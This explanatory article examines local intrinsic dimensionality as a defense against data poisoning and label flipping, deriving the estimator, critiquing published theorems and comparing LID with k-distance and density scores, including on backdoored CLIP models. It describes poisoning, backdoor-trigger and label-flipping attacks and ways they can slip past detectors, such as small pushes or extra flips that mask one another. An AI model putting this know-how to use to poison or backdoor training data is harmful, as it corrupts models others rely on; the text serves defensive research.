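# Local intrinsic dimensionality as a defense against data poisoning and label flipping

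## Poisoned training data and local intrinsic dimensionality

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples or adds new ones. This can make the trained system commit more errors, or specific errors the attacker wants. One family of defenses looks for the tampered examples by measuring the distances from each training point to its nearest neighbours. The defender uses these distances to compute a single number for each point, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID, or local dimension). The defender treats points with unusual values as suspect and removes them or reduces their influence.

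### Training data, labels and loss

In supervised learning, a developer gives a training algorithm many examples, each with features (a list of numbers) and a label (the right answer). For an email, the features might be word counts and the label "spam" or "legitimate". The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the model's outputs and the labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes classification, where labels are discrete, from regression, where they are continuous. In both, the algorithm minimizes a sum of losses over the training points, so anyone who controls some of those points has some control over the resulting model.

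A support vector machine (SVM) classifies points into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It computes a score ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b for a point x and predicts the class from the score's sign, so the decision boundary lies where the score is zero. Training looks for the boundary with the widest margin, the strip around the boundary that should stay clear of points. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. Because real classes overlap, each point has a slack ξ_i, the amount by which it falls short of its own side of the margin. Training minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i, where the constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. Φ maps points into a higher-dimensional space, in which a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one among the original features. A kernel function gives the inner products in that space without computing Φ. The common radial basis function kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x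 − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. An attacker can exploit the fact that slack has no upper limit. A mislabelled point deep inside the other class has a very large slack, and training can lower the total by bending the boundary towards it. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite a finding by Zhang and Yang that linear SVMs degrade significantly when only 5% of the labels are wrong.

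Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, w·x + b. Training chooses w and b to minimize Σ (y_i − w·x_i − b)² + λ‖w‖². The first term is the sum of squared errors, and the second penalizes large weights with strength λ, which makes the model less sensitive to noise in the data. Because the errors are squared, an error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the sum as an error of 1, so a few points with extreme features and wrong target values can change the whole fit. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) lists ridge regression among the models that researchers have poisoned, in that case when it selected features for malware detection.

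### Poisoning and label flipping

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The poison rate is the fraction of the data that the adversary controls. Attackers usually get the opportunity because people scrape data from the web or accept it from users and paid strangers. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, mention a group of extremists who submitted wrongly labelled photographs to corrupt Google's image search. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker fills spam messages with words from ordinary email. After training on these messages, the filter gives ordinary email a higher spam score.

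Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker changes only the labels. The features stay the same, so the altered examples contain no odd-looking artefacts for a reviewer to notice. An attacker can flip labels at random or, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes, choose the points where a flip does the most harm. Random flipping needs almost no knowledge of the model, but NIST warns that ruining overall accuracy may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples.

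Stronger attacks treat the choice of poison as an optimization problem with a second one nested inside it. Let D be the clean training data, P the poison, V a clean validation set and L the loss. The attacker then looks for

the P that maximizes L(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimizes L(D ∪ P, θ).

The inner problem is the victim's training run, and the outer problem is the attacker's search over poisons. For SVMs and ridge regression, the attacker can solve the inner problem exactly, which is one reason the early literature concentrated on these models. For neural networks, the attacker has to approximate the solution.

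This formula describes an attack on overall accuracy, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate and NIST calls an availability attack. A targeted attack aims at a few chosen test inputs, such as images of one person's face, and leaves other predictions mostly alone. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and later adds that trigger to inputs. A loss of overall accuracy tends to show up in ordinary performance metrics, but a model with a targeted flaw or a backdoor can pass the usual tests. Weerasinghe and colleagues, whose defense weights an SVM's training points by local dimension, consider only attackers who want to cause as many errors as possible.

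### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Partial knowledge can be enough for an effective attack, because an attacker can collect similar data, train a surrogate model, compute the best poison against the surrogate and use it on the real target. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because it gives a worst case and because a defense that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

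An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and designs the poison to get past it. NIST counts such attacks as white-box, but papers on particular defenses often use the term more narrowly. Weerasinghe and colleagues give their label-flipping attacker "perfect knowledge" of the attacked system. They list this knowledge as the training data and the SVM's parameters C and γ, and their list does not include the defense. A defense can therefore do well against a white-box attacker who doesn't know about it, but that result is little evidence of how well it would work once attackers learn of it.

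An intermediate case is the stealthy attacker, who accepts less damage in exchange for a lower chance of detection, for example by poisoning fewer points or moving each one less. This attacker need not know which defense is in use. According to NIST, cleaning the training data works better against backdoor attacks when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and less well when the poisoning is stealthy.

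### Filtering and weighting

A defender who has scored how suspicious each training point is can filter or weight the points. Filtering removes the most suspicious points before training. An early method by Nelson and colleagues, which NIST describes, excluded any sample that made the model less accurate when added, and later methods used outlier detectors or clustering. Weighting keeps every point but multiplies its loss by a factor β_i, so training minimizes Σ β_i ℓ_i instead of Σ ℓ_i. A factor of 1 leaves the point's loss unchanged, and a factor of 0 has the same effect as filtering the point out.

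The choice between filtering and weighting depends on how often the score is wrong. Suppose a defender flags 100 points, of which 60 are poisoned and 40 are clean. Filtering removes all 60 poisoned points but also loses the 40 clean ones. With a weight of 0.1, the poisoned points keep the influence of 6 ordinary points and the clean ones keep the influence of 4. Weighting therefore reduces the harm from false alarms but lets some poison through. False alarms can be harmful because clean points that look odd are often rare or borderline cases, which a classifier needs to place its boundary. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, note that even human experts who remove suspect samples by hand risk losing such points. Hand-checking is feasible for flipped labels on photographs, at least in small datasets. It is impractical for data like radio-traffic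 statistics because nobody can tell the correct label from the numbers.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A defender needs a suspicion score that comes from the data alone. Local dimension, a measure that the computer scientist Michael Houle proposed, starts from a fact about volumes. Doubling the radius doubles the length of a line segment, multiplies the area of a disc by four and multiplies the volume of a ball by eight. In m dimensions volume grows as r^m, and so two volumes with the same centre are enough to recover the dimension:

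m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

For the disc this gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. In a dataset, we can count points instead of measuring volume. If points lie evenly over a gently curved sheet, doubling a small radius around one of them takes in about four times as many neighbours, whether the surrounding space has three dimensions or three hundred.

To make this exact, let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. F takes the place of volume. Comparing the radius r with a slightly larger radius (1 + ε)r, and letting ε shrink to zero, turns the ratio of logarithms into

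LID at distance r = r F′(r) / F(r),

where F′ is the rate at which F increases with r. The LID of x is the limit of this quantity as r goes to zero. It is a ratio of percentages: where LID is 6, a radius 1% larger takes in about 6% more neighbours. If F(r) = c·r^m, the formula gives r·c·m·r^(m−1) / (c·r^m), which is m, as it should be. Real data follow no such tidy law, and the result is seldom a whole number.

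Local intrinsic dimensionality tends to be far below the number of features. In *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2015), Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues measured it at 10,000 points of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. The mean was about 6.3, with a standard deviation of 2.7. In a set of object photographs with 641 features, the mean was about 2.2. The spread within each set is more useful to a defender than the mean because it shows that local dimension varies from point to point.

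### Estimating it from neighbour distances

Nobody knows F for a real dataset, so the defender works from the distances r_1, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the largest of which is r_max. Assume that F follows a power law with exponent m out to r_max. The probability density of finding a neighbour at distance r is then (m/r_max)(r/r_max)^(m−1), and the log-likelihood of m, leaving out a term that does not involve m, is

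k ln m + (m − 1) Σ ln(r_i/r_max).

Its derivative is k/m + Σ ln(r_i/r_max). Setting that to zero and solving for m gives the maximum-likelihood estimator:

LID estimate = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_max)].

The estimator is minus the inverse of the mean log-ratio. Amsaleg and colleagues derived it from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, and noted that it has the form of the older Hill estimator for power-law tails. Levina and Bickel had derived it in 2004 by modelling the neighbours as randomly scattered points with roughly constant density. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) counts their method among the most influential in the field.

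For example, suppose k = 4. Point A has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and point B has them at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4.

| Neighbour | A: distance | A: ln(r_i/r_max) | B: distance | B: ln(r_i/r_max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | −1.386 | 3 | −0.288 |
| 2nd | 2 | −0.693 | 3.5 | −0.134 |
| 3rd | 3 | −0.288 | 3.8 | −0.051 |
| 4th | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | | −0.592 | | −0.118 |
| LID estimate | | about 1.7 | | about 8.5 |

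B scores five times as high although its farthest neighbour is no farther away. When all the neighbours are about equally distant, every ratio r_i/r_max is close to 1, every logarithm is close to 0, and the inverse of their mean is large. Distances cluster this way in high dimensions because a high-dimensional ball has nearly all its volume close to its surface. The region within half the radius contains a quarter of a disc's area but only 1/1,024 of a ten-dimensional ball's volume. A point surrounded by empty space, with many neighbours at about the same distance beyond it, therefore looks like a point in a high-dimensional region.

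An outlier near a tight cluster has the same pattern of neighbour distances. With neighbours at 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10, the estimate is about 66, even if all five points lie on a plane. For such a point, the estimate mainly reflects its isolation, not dimension in the everyday sense. Amsaleg and colleagues saw something similar in a large image collection, where the high-scoring points they examined were "in some sense outliers". An attacker who pushes a point away from clean data can also produce this pattern, and *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds that connect the size of the push to the local dimension. Flipping a label doesn't move any points, so plain LID stays the same, and a defense against flips has to use the labels when choosing neighbours.

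The formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by a constant doesn't change the estimate. Neighbours at 100, 200, 300 and 400 give 1.7, just as neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4 do. (Rescaling a single feature can change the estimate, because it changes some distances more than others.) Local dimension therefore differs from density, which would be much lower in the first neighbourhood. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the reverse example, in which two points have the same estimated density but different local dimensions, about 4.36 and 1.53. Both points have 50 neighbours within the same range, at the same mean distance of 0.19.

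### The choice of k and of the mini-batch

An LID estimate from four neighbours is very noisy. Amsaleg and colleagues show that when the number of neighbours k is large, the estimate's standard deviation is about LID/√k, which is 10% of the value at k = 100 and 22% at k = 20. The rule is only rough at k = 4, but it suggests an error of around half the value. In their experiments on artificial data, the estimates stabilised with samples on the order of 100.

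A larger k also has a drawback, because the definition concerns the limit of small distances and the hundredth neighbour may belong to a different cluster. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities*, point out that outlier detectors typically look at 20 neighbours or fewer, far fewer than the usual estimators need. To get more information from the same few points, they also use the distances among the neighbours. The defenses discussed so far use the simple formula.

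Even a sensible k leaves some bias. On 1,000 points spread evenly through a 24-dimensional cube, the 2015 experiments gave an average estimate of about 14, and 10,000 points raised it only to about 17. A defender can tolerate this bias if the estimates for clean and poisoned points are off by similar amounts, since the defense only compares them.

Finding the nearest neighbours of every point in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so most researchers in this area approximate further by searching only within a random mini-batch. Ma, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 points, and measured distances between a neural network's internal activations instead of between raw images. Ma, Li and colleagues used batches of 100 with k set to 20 or 30. Sampling makes the neighbourhood much less local, because the 20 nearest points in a random 100 reach about as far as the 10,000 nearest in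 a full set of 50,000. It also adds noise, because the same point gets a different score in a different batch. Ma, Li and colleagues could still use these coarse estimates to detect images that an attacker had altered at test time, which is a related but different problem from poisoning. Batches of 1,000 improved detection further.

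## Why a poisoned point might have an unusual local dimension

Defenders who use local dimension expect poisoned points to have unusual values of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The attack moves a training point away from the clean data.
2. The distances from the moved point to its nearest neighbours then form an abnormal pattern.
3. This pattern gives the point an abnormal LID.
4. Few clean points have an LID like that.

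Researchers built several defenses on this argument before anyone had analysed it mathematically. In 2021 Weerasinghe and colleagues, who had designed some of those defenses, published an analysis of how LID changes when an attacker moves a point. The analysis does not cover the premise about clean points. A defense needs that premise too, because LID cannot distinguish poisoned points from clean ones if many clean points score just as high.

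### A point pushed off a line

Suppose that clean points lie one unit apart along a long straight line, and an attacker pushes one of them sideways. Its ten nearest neighbours are the five points on each side of the gap it left. The estimator from the previous section gives these values:

| Sideways push | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to tenth neighbour | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
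| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 5.001 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 5.10 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 7.07 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 11.18 | 16.4 |

The estimate starts at 1.5 rather than 1, the true dimension of a line, because ten evenly spaced neighbours are a coarse sample. The push lengthens the short distances more than the long ones. Before the push, the tenth neighbour is five times as far away as the nearest. After a push of 10 units, it is only about 11% farther away than the nearest. Nearly equal distances give a high LID.

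The effect on LID depends on the size and direction of the push. A push of 0.1 barely changes it. If the attacker slid the point along the line and left it between two other clean points, it would again have close neighbours and an ordinary LID.

### Bounds on the moved point's LID

The 2021 analysis uses three points. Point a is a clean training point, b is the place to which the attacker moves it, and c is another clean point that serves as a reference. Let x be the distance from a to c, and y the distance from b to c. The attacker moves the point by a distance δx, so δ measures the push as a multiple of x. Let F_b(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of b. The main theorem is

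ln[F_b(y) / F_b(δx)] / ln(y/(δx) + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln[F_b(y) / F_b(δx)] / ln(y/(δx) − η),

where η is a small positive number. It holds for large enough datasets, provided that b is closer to a than to c and that LID varies continuously around b.

This is the volume formula for dimension, with probability in place of volume. The smaller ball around b reaches as far as a, and the larger one reaches as far as c. The proof starts from Houle's result that F_b(y)/F_b(δx) equals (y/(δx)) to the power LID(b), times a correction factor that approaches 1 at small distances. Taking logarithms and bounding the correction factor gives the two bounds, which converge to the same value as η approaches zero.

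If the attacker moves the point directly away from c, then y = (1 + δ)x and the ratio y/(δx) is 1 + 1/δ. The logarithm of this ratio falls from 1.10 at δ = 0.5 to 0.69 at δ = 1 and 0.34 at δ = 2.5. Both bounds divide by this logarithm, so a larger push raises them as long as the numerator does not shrink equally fast.

The numerator can shrink as fast as the denominator. If the data lie evenly around b, so that F_b(r) = c·r^m for some constant c, then the numerator is m times the logarithm of y/(δx). With η close to zero, both bounds equal m whatever the value of δ. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that a bigger push means a higher LID. For that, the data must also be arranged so that b has few points nearby and many more a little farther out. Weerasinghe and colleagues argue that LID rises because F_b(δx) cannot exceed 1, but this limit does not stop the numerator from falling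 towards zero.

The direction of the push enters through y. If θ is the angle at a between the push and the direction of c, the law of cosines gives

y² = x²(1 + δ² − 2δ cos θ).

The moved point is farther from c than before when δ > 2 cos θ, and nearer when δ < 2 cos θ. With δ and the two probabilities held fixed, a larger y lowers both bounds. But in real data F_b(y) grows with y, which has the opposite effect, so the formula gives no simple rule for whether the bounds rise or fall.

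A second theorem replaces y/(δx) with 1/δ, its value when the push leaves the distance to c unchanged. For a point that ends up farther from c, it states that LID(b) is greater than ln[F_b(y)/F_b(δx)] / ln(1/δ + η), which is higher than the main theorem's lower bound. Weerasinghe and colleagues call this the theorem's most important result, but the inequality does not follow from the main theorem and can be false. If the data lie evenly in six dimensions and the push moves the point by half of x directly away from c, LID(b) is 6, but the claimed lower bound is about 9.5 when η is small. The main theorem does not depend on this replacement.

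The theorems also describe the limit of LID as distance shrinks to zero, whereas every defense measures LID over a neighbourhood of finite size. They require some chance of finding data arbitrarily close to b, so they do not apply to a point in empty space. Where the data have a smooth, positive density in all d dimensions, the limit is d for moved and unmoved points alike, and the rise in the table above comes from measuring over a finite neighbourhood. Experiments are therefore a better guide here than the theorems.

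### The test on images

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the main theorem on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. They picked 50 random images from each set to serve as the point a, and worked within random subsets of 1,000 or 5,000 images, with k set to 100 or 1,000. The point c was a's (k/2)-th nearest neighbour. They then moved each image in the direction that most increased a model's training error, and estimated F_b by smoothing the observed distances into a continuous distribution.

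As δ rose to 2.5, the averages of the lower bound, the LID estimate and the upper bound all increased, so on these images the numerator did not cancel the effect of the denominator. The bounds became numerically unstable near δ = 0. Weerasinghe and colleagues consider this harmless, because an attacker has to move a point some distance to influence the model. They add that attackers tend to limit their changes to avoid detection. The upper part of the tested range is large by that standard. With k = 100, a δ of 2.5 puts the altered image 2.5 times as far from the original as the original's fiftieth-nearest neighbour.

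They also found that the attack moved an image towards c in 5.56% of cases on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10. They offer this as preliminary support for the idea that attacks push points away from clean data. The evidence is weak because a random push would give a similar result. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a random push on CIFAR-10, cos θ would typically be about 0.02 in size, so nearly any such push longer than a tenth of x would leave the image farther from c.

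### From a higher LID to a usable detector

If the lower bound on LID rises with the size of the push, as it did on these images, an image moved far enough will have an LID above some threshold. To separate poisoned points from clean ones, a defender also needs most clean points to have an LID below that threshold. The 2021 paper doesn't show that they do, and it doesn't test how well LID separates moved points from unmoved ones in a mixture.

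The clean MNIST digits in the previous section had a mean LID of about 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7. A push that doubles one digit's LID from 4 to 8 leaves it within one standard deviation of the mean. The experiment compared each image with its own earlier position, but a defender sees only the later position.

Measurements on poisoned training sets are mixed. *COLLIDER* (2022), which presents a method for training neural networks on backdoored data, reports that backdoored CIFAR-10 images generally have higher LID than clean ones. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) reports results that vary by dataset. With 16% of the training data poisoned, the LID values of poisoned and clean points were distinguishable in a dataset with many features but overlapped heavily in a set of electrical-grid simulations with only 12. The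 paper's explanation is that LID is normally below the number of features, so a dataset with few features leaves little room for values to differ.

Even the direction of the difference varies. *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019) gives a worked example from the regression research in which the poisoned point has an LID of 5.22 and its ten neighbours average about 15.1. This point stands out because its LID is too low, whereas the 2021 bounds are meant to explain LIDs that are too high. The regression defense therefore treats an LID far below the neighbours' average as suspicious. Predicting an "unusual" LID is safer than predicting a high one, but it is also a weaker prediction, because a defender has to know or guess whether to look for high or low values.

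### Local dimension, distance and density

The case for LID draws on research on outlier detection, which aims to find points that deviate from the rest for any reason. von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, proposed an outlier score that uses intrinsic dimension instead of the density estimate used in classic scores. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, cite later empirical evidence that outliers tend to have high LID. This correlation supports using LID as a clue, but it doesn't show that LID is better than simpler measures computed from the same neighbour distances.

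The simplest such measure is the k-distance, the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. It is large for isolated points, but also for ordinary points in a sparse region. Density-ratio scores correct for this by comparing a point with its neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) of a point q is

SLOF(q) = average over q's k neighbours o of [k-distance(q) / k-distance(o)].

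A value near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours. LID uses only the distances from q to its neighbours, so it doesn't make this comparison.

Anderberg and colleagues point out that SLOF treats every region as if it were one-dimensional. If q's k-distance is twice that of its neighbours, SLOF is 2 whatever the dimension, but the density around q is a quarter of its neighbours' on a surface and 1/1,024 of theirs in a ten-dimensional region. Their score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio in the SLOF formula to the power of the neighbour's estimated LID, which gives 4 and 1,024 in these two cases. On 393 real datasets, DAO ranked better on average than SLOF, k-distance and the original local outlier factor. But DAO uses LID to correct a density comparison, so this result is not evidence that LID works well as a score by itself.

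Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested all four scores on the same poisoned points. They studied CLIP, which trains one network on images and another on captions so that matching pairs get similar internal representations. They poisoned between 0.01% and 0.1% of a web dataset of captioned images, trained CLIP on it, and computed each image's scores from the distances between its representation and others in a random batch. They did this for ten attacks and two kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16.

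Their measure of success, the AUC, is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. A coin toss would give 50%. These are five of the 20 results:

| Image network and attack | LID | k-distance | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, small patch | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, blended-in picture | 54.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B-16, small patch | 45.4% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
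| ViT-B-16, blended-in picture | 12.9% | 99.7% | 88.4% | 84.5% |
| ViT-B-16, patch with captions unchanged | 70.3% | 69.2% | 71.5% | 70.8% |

LID beat k-distance in only one of the 20 cases, by about one percentage point. LID's AUC was below 50% in six cases, so poisoned images tended to have lower LID than clean ones in those cases. The AUC of k-distance was above 95% in 17 cases. Correcting for dimension did not help much, as DAO was worse than SLOF, sometimes only slightly, in eight of the ten cases with ViT-B-16.

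These results show that the weak step in the argument is the inference from isolation to high LID. The poisoned images did sit away from the clean ones, or k-distance could not have detected them. Their LID was probably not high because, as Huang and colleagues observed, backdoored images lie close to one another and far from everything else. One near-duplicate in the batch is enough to lower a point's LID sharply, but it barely changes the distance to the k-th neighbour. The finding concerns backdoors in one type of neural network, and LID may do better on attacks against SVMs or regression. Still, a defender who has computed neighbour distances already has the k-distance, and an experiment that reports LID without k-distance does not show whether LID contributed anything.

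### Small pushes, mixed dimensions, rare examples and flipped labels

The premises are hardest to defend when the attack is subtle or the clean data are uneven. For example, in the table of points on a line, a push of a tenth of the spacing left the estimate at 1.5. Weerasinghe and colleagues reply that harmful pushes have to be large. This is reasonable for an attacker who poisons a few points to cause as many errors as possible, but less convincing for one who makes small changes to many points.

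How far poisoning appears to move a point also depends on the space in which the defender measures distance. A patch in the corner changes few of an image's pixels, so the patched image may stay close to the original in pixel space. But in the CLIP experiments, the trained network's representations of patched images were far from those of clean ones. A defender can sometimes detect a small change by measuring distances between a trained model's representations, but must first train a model on the suspect data.

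Clean regions can also differ in dimension. Anderberg and colleagues built 480 artificial datasets, each with two clusters of 800 points in a 32-dimensional space. One cluster always had eight dimensions, and the other had between 2 and 32. When both had eight, k-distance, SLOF and DAO performed equally well. For each dimension by which the clusters differed, k-distance fell behind DAO by almost one percentage point of AUC. Anderberg and colleagues explain that distances are generally longer in a high-dimensional cluster, so a single distance cut-off tends to flag its ordinary members.

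A single cut-off on LID has the same fault in a more direct form, since ordinary points in a high-dimensional cluster have high LID by definition. Suppose clean points have an LID of about 3 in one region and about 12 in another. An attacker could triple the LID of a point in the first region, and a cut-off that accepts the clean points in the second would still accept it. The natural remedy is to compare each point's LID with its neighbours' values, as the regression defense does.

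Comparing a point with its neighbours does not help separate rare but genuine examples from poisoned ones. In the artificial datasets just described, Anderberg and colleagues drew every point from one of the two clusters and labelled as outliers those that fell in the outermost 5% of their own cluster. A detector that succeeds on this benchmark is therefore flagging genuine points. In a poisoned dataset, such points could score as high as the attacker's.

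When poisoning is rare, filtering can remove far more clean data than poisoned data. Huang and colleagues had about 2.3 million image-caption pairs, so a poison rate of 0.01% means roughly 230 poisoned pairs. Removing the most suspicious 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch attack, but that is about 23,000 pairs, at least 99% of them clean. Even removing 10% did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy on clean images. Many of the odd images were junk, such as placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. A small, carefully collected dataset would have less junk to remove.

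Some of the odd images were harmful even though no attacker had planted them. Nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake appeared 798 times with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a pattern associated with the cake from their trained model. When they added this pattern to other images, the model mistook 92% of them for the cake. An outlier score doesn't measure intent, so it can find accidental problems like this as well as deliberate ones.

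This argument fails for label flipping, which doesn't move the point and so leaves its LID unchanged. The defender can instead compute LID using only neighbours with the same label, which gives the label-dependent LID. If an attacker relabels a photograph of a cat as "dog", the photograph is still close to the other cats but far from the nearest points labelled "dog". Compared with those points, it looks much like one that someone has pushed out of the dog cluster, so its label-dependent LID can change even though it hasn't moved.

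A flipped point has an unusual local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) only if the two classes occupy separate regions. Where the classes mix, a flipped point has close neighbours with its new label as well as its old one, so its distances to them look normal. Weerasinghe and colleagues expected the LID values of flipped and unflipped points to overlap in such data if they measured distance among the original features, so for their SVM defense they measured it after a transformation meant to separate the classes.

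## Weighting a support vector machine's training points by local dimension

K-LID-SVM, a defense by Weerasinghe and colleagues, gives each training point a weight between 0.1 and 1 according to its local dimension, then trains an SVM on the weighted points. They designed it for a network of radio listeners that learn to tell malicious transmitters from civilian ones, but the method is not specific to radio. They use the same procedure whether an attacker flips the points' labels or alters their features.

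### Local dimension within and between classes

Plain LID ignores labels, so they define three versions that use them:

- In-class LID uses only neighbours with the same label as the point.
- Out-class LID uses only neighbours with the other label.
- Cross-class LID is the in-class value divided by the out-class value.

The experiments use cross-class LID. To see how a flip affects it, suppose seven points labelled −1 lie at positions 0, 1, …, 6 on a line, and seven points labelled +1 lie at 10, 11, …, 16. With k = 4, the point at 0 has same-label neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give an in-class LID of 1.69. Its nearest neighbours in the other class are at distances 10, 11, 12 and 13. These are nearly equal, so the out-class LID is much higher. If an attacker flips the point's label, the two sets of neighbours trade places:

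| Label of the point at 0 | In-class LID | Out-class LID | Cross-class LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 1.69 | 7.85 | 0.22 |
| +1 (flipped) | 7.85 | 1.69 | 4.65 |

If the other labels stay the same, flipping a point's label changes its cross-class LID to the reciprocal. A value close to 1 would barely change, and the defender could not detect the flip. In this example, all the clean points have values between 0.21 and 0.56, so the flipped point is easy to pick out. A flip next to the gap is harder to spot, since it raises the value of the point at 6 from 0.44 to only 2.25.

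A second flip can hide the first. If the attacker flips the points at both 0 and 1, each has a close neighbour with its new label, and the clean point at 2 has two close neighbours with the wrong one:

| Point | In-class LID | Out-class LID | Cross-class LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flipped) | 1.45 | 2.42 | 0.60 |
| 1 (flipped) | 1.48 | 1.69 | 0.88 |
| 2 (clean) | 1.69 | 1.05 | 1.61 |

The clean point now looks more suspicious than either flipped one. Using only four neighbours exaggerates the effect. Weerasinghe and colleagues tuned k between 10 and 99 in random batches of 100 points, where one other flipped point would have less effect. But they suspect that something similar happens when an attacker flips 30% of the labels, because a flipped point's batch is then more likely to contain other flipped points. At that rate, the values of flipped and clean points overlapped heavily.

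They argue that a point with altered features lies near the other points with its label but not among them, so its distances to them should form an abnormal pattern. This applies the previous section's general argument within a class.

### The kernel distance

To cope with classes that mix, Weerasinghe and colleagues measure distance through the radial basis function kernel, K = exp(−γΔ²), where Δ is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two points. Because K measures similarity and LID needs a distance, they take the reciprocal and subtract 1, so that identical points are at distance zero:

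t = 1/K − 1 = exp(γΔ²) − 1.

K-LID is the usual estimator with t in place of the ordinary distance:

K-LID estimate = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(t_i/t_max)].

The in-class, out-class and cross-class versions follow as before. A theorem connects K-LID to Euclidean LID:

LID at distance Δ = [2γΔ² exp(γΔ²) / (exp(γΔ²) − 1)] × K-LID at distance t.

This is a special case of a result that Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, proves for any strictly increasing, differentiable change of distance. A ball around a point contains the same neighbours whether we measure its radius as Δ or as t, but the two measures grow at different rates. If increasing Δ by 1% increases t by about s%, then LID is s times K-LID. For example, suppose LID is 6 and s is 3. Increasing Δ by 1% adds 6% more neighbours and increases t by 3%, so each 1% increase in t adds 2% more neighbours and K-LID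 is 2. For t = g(Δ), s equals Δg′(Δ)/g(Δ). Substituting g(Δ) = exp(γΔ²) − 1, whose derivative is 2γΔ exp(γΔ²), gives the factor in square brackets.

Weerasinghe and colleagues describe the two quantities as proportional, but the factor between them varies with distance. It is about 2 when γΔ² is close to 0, 3.2 when γΔ² is 1, and 10 when γΔ² is 5. In the limit of small distances, where the theory defines LID, K-LID is exactly half of LID at every point. Halving every value doesn't help distinguish poisoned points from clean ones, and the halving cancels out in the cross-class ratio. Any advantage of K-LID must therefore come from neighbours at finite distances, where the factor differs from point to point.

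### The same neighbours with different spacing

Because t rises whenever Δ does, the kernel distance leaves every point's neighbours in the same order. Pavlu (2014), in *Local Classification*, a set of course notes, makes this observation about nearest-neighbour classifiers: if a kernel is monotonic in the distance, the k closest neighbours stay the same. A flipped point that has five close neighbours with its new label has the same five under K-LID. What changes is the spacing, since t stretches long distances more than short ones. (One practical benefit is that a defender who tries many values of γ needs to find the neighbours only once.)

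Weerasinghe and colleagues explain K-LID differently. They argue that interwoven classes must be transformed into a high-dimensional space that separates them well, as in SVM training, and that K-LID measures local dimension in that space. An SVM with this kernel can separate classes that no flat boundary could separate in the original features. But points from two classes can be close neighbours even when a flat boundary separates the classes. The SVM's score sums kernel values for many training points, each with its own coefficient, whereas K-LID uses only the distances from one point to its nearest neighbours.

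t is also not the distance in the transformed space. Weerasinghe and colleagues state that they cannot use Euclidean distance there because the radial kernel provides only inner products. But inner products determine lengths and distances, as Pavlu also notes. The squared distance between two transformed points is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′), which for this kernel is 2 − 2K. As two points move apart, the true distance √(2 − 2K) levels off at √2, while t grows without limit. Both distances rank neighbours identically, but the true distance compresses the gaps between far neighbours and t widens them.

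The point at 0 in the earlier example shows how much the spacing matters. These are its cross-class values when it is the only flipped point:

| Distance measure | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance Δ | 0.22 | 4.65 |
| t with γ = 0.001 | 0.23 | 4.35 |
| t with γ = 0.01 | 0.39 | 2.59 |
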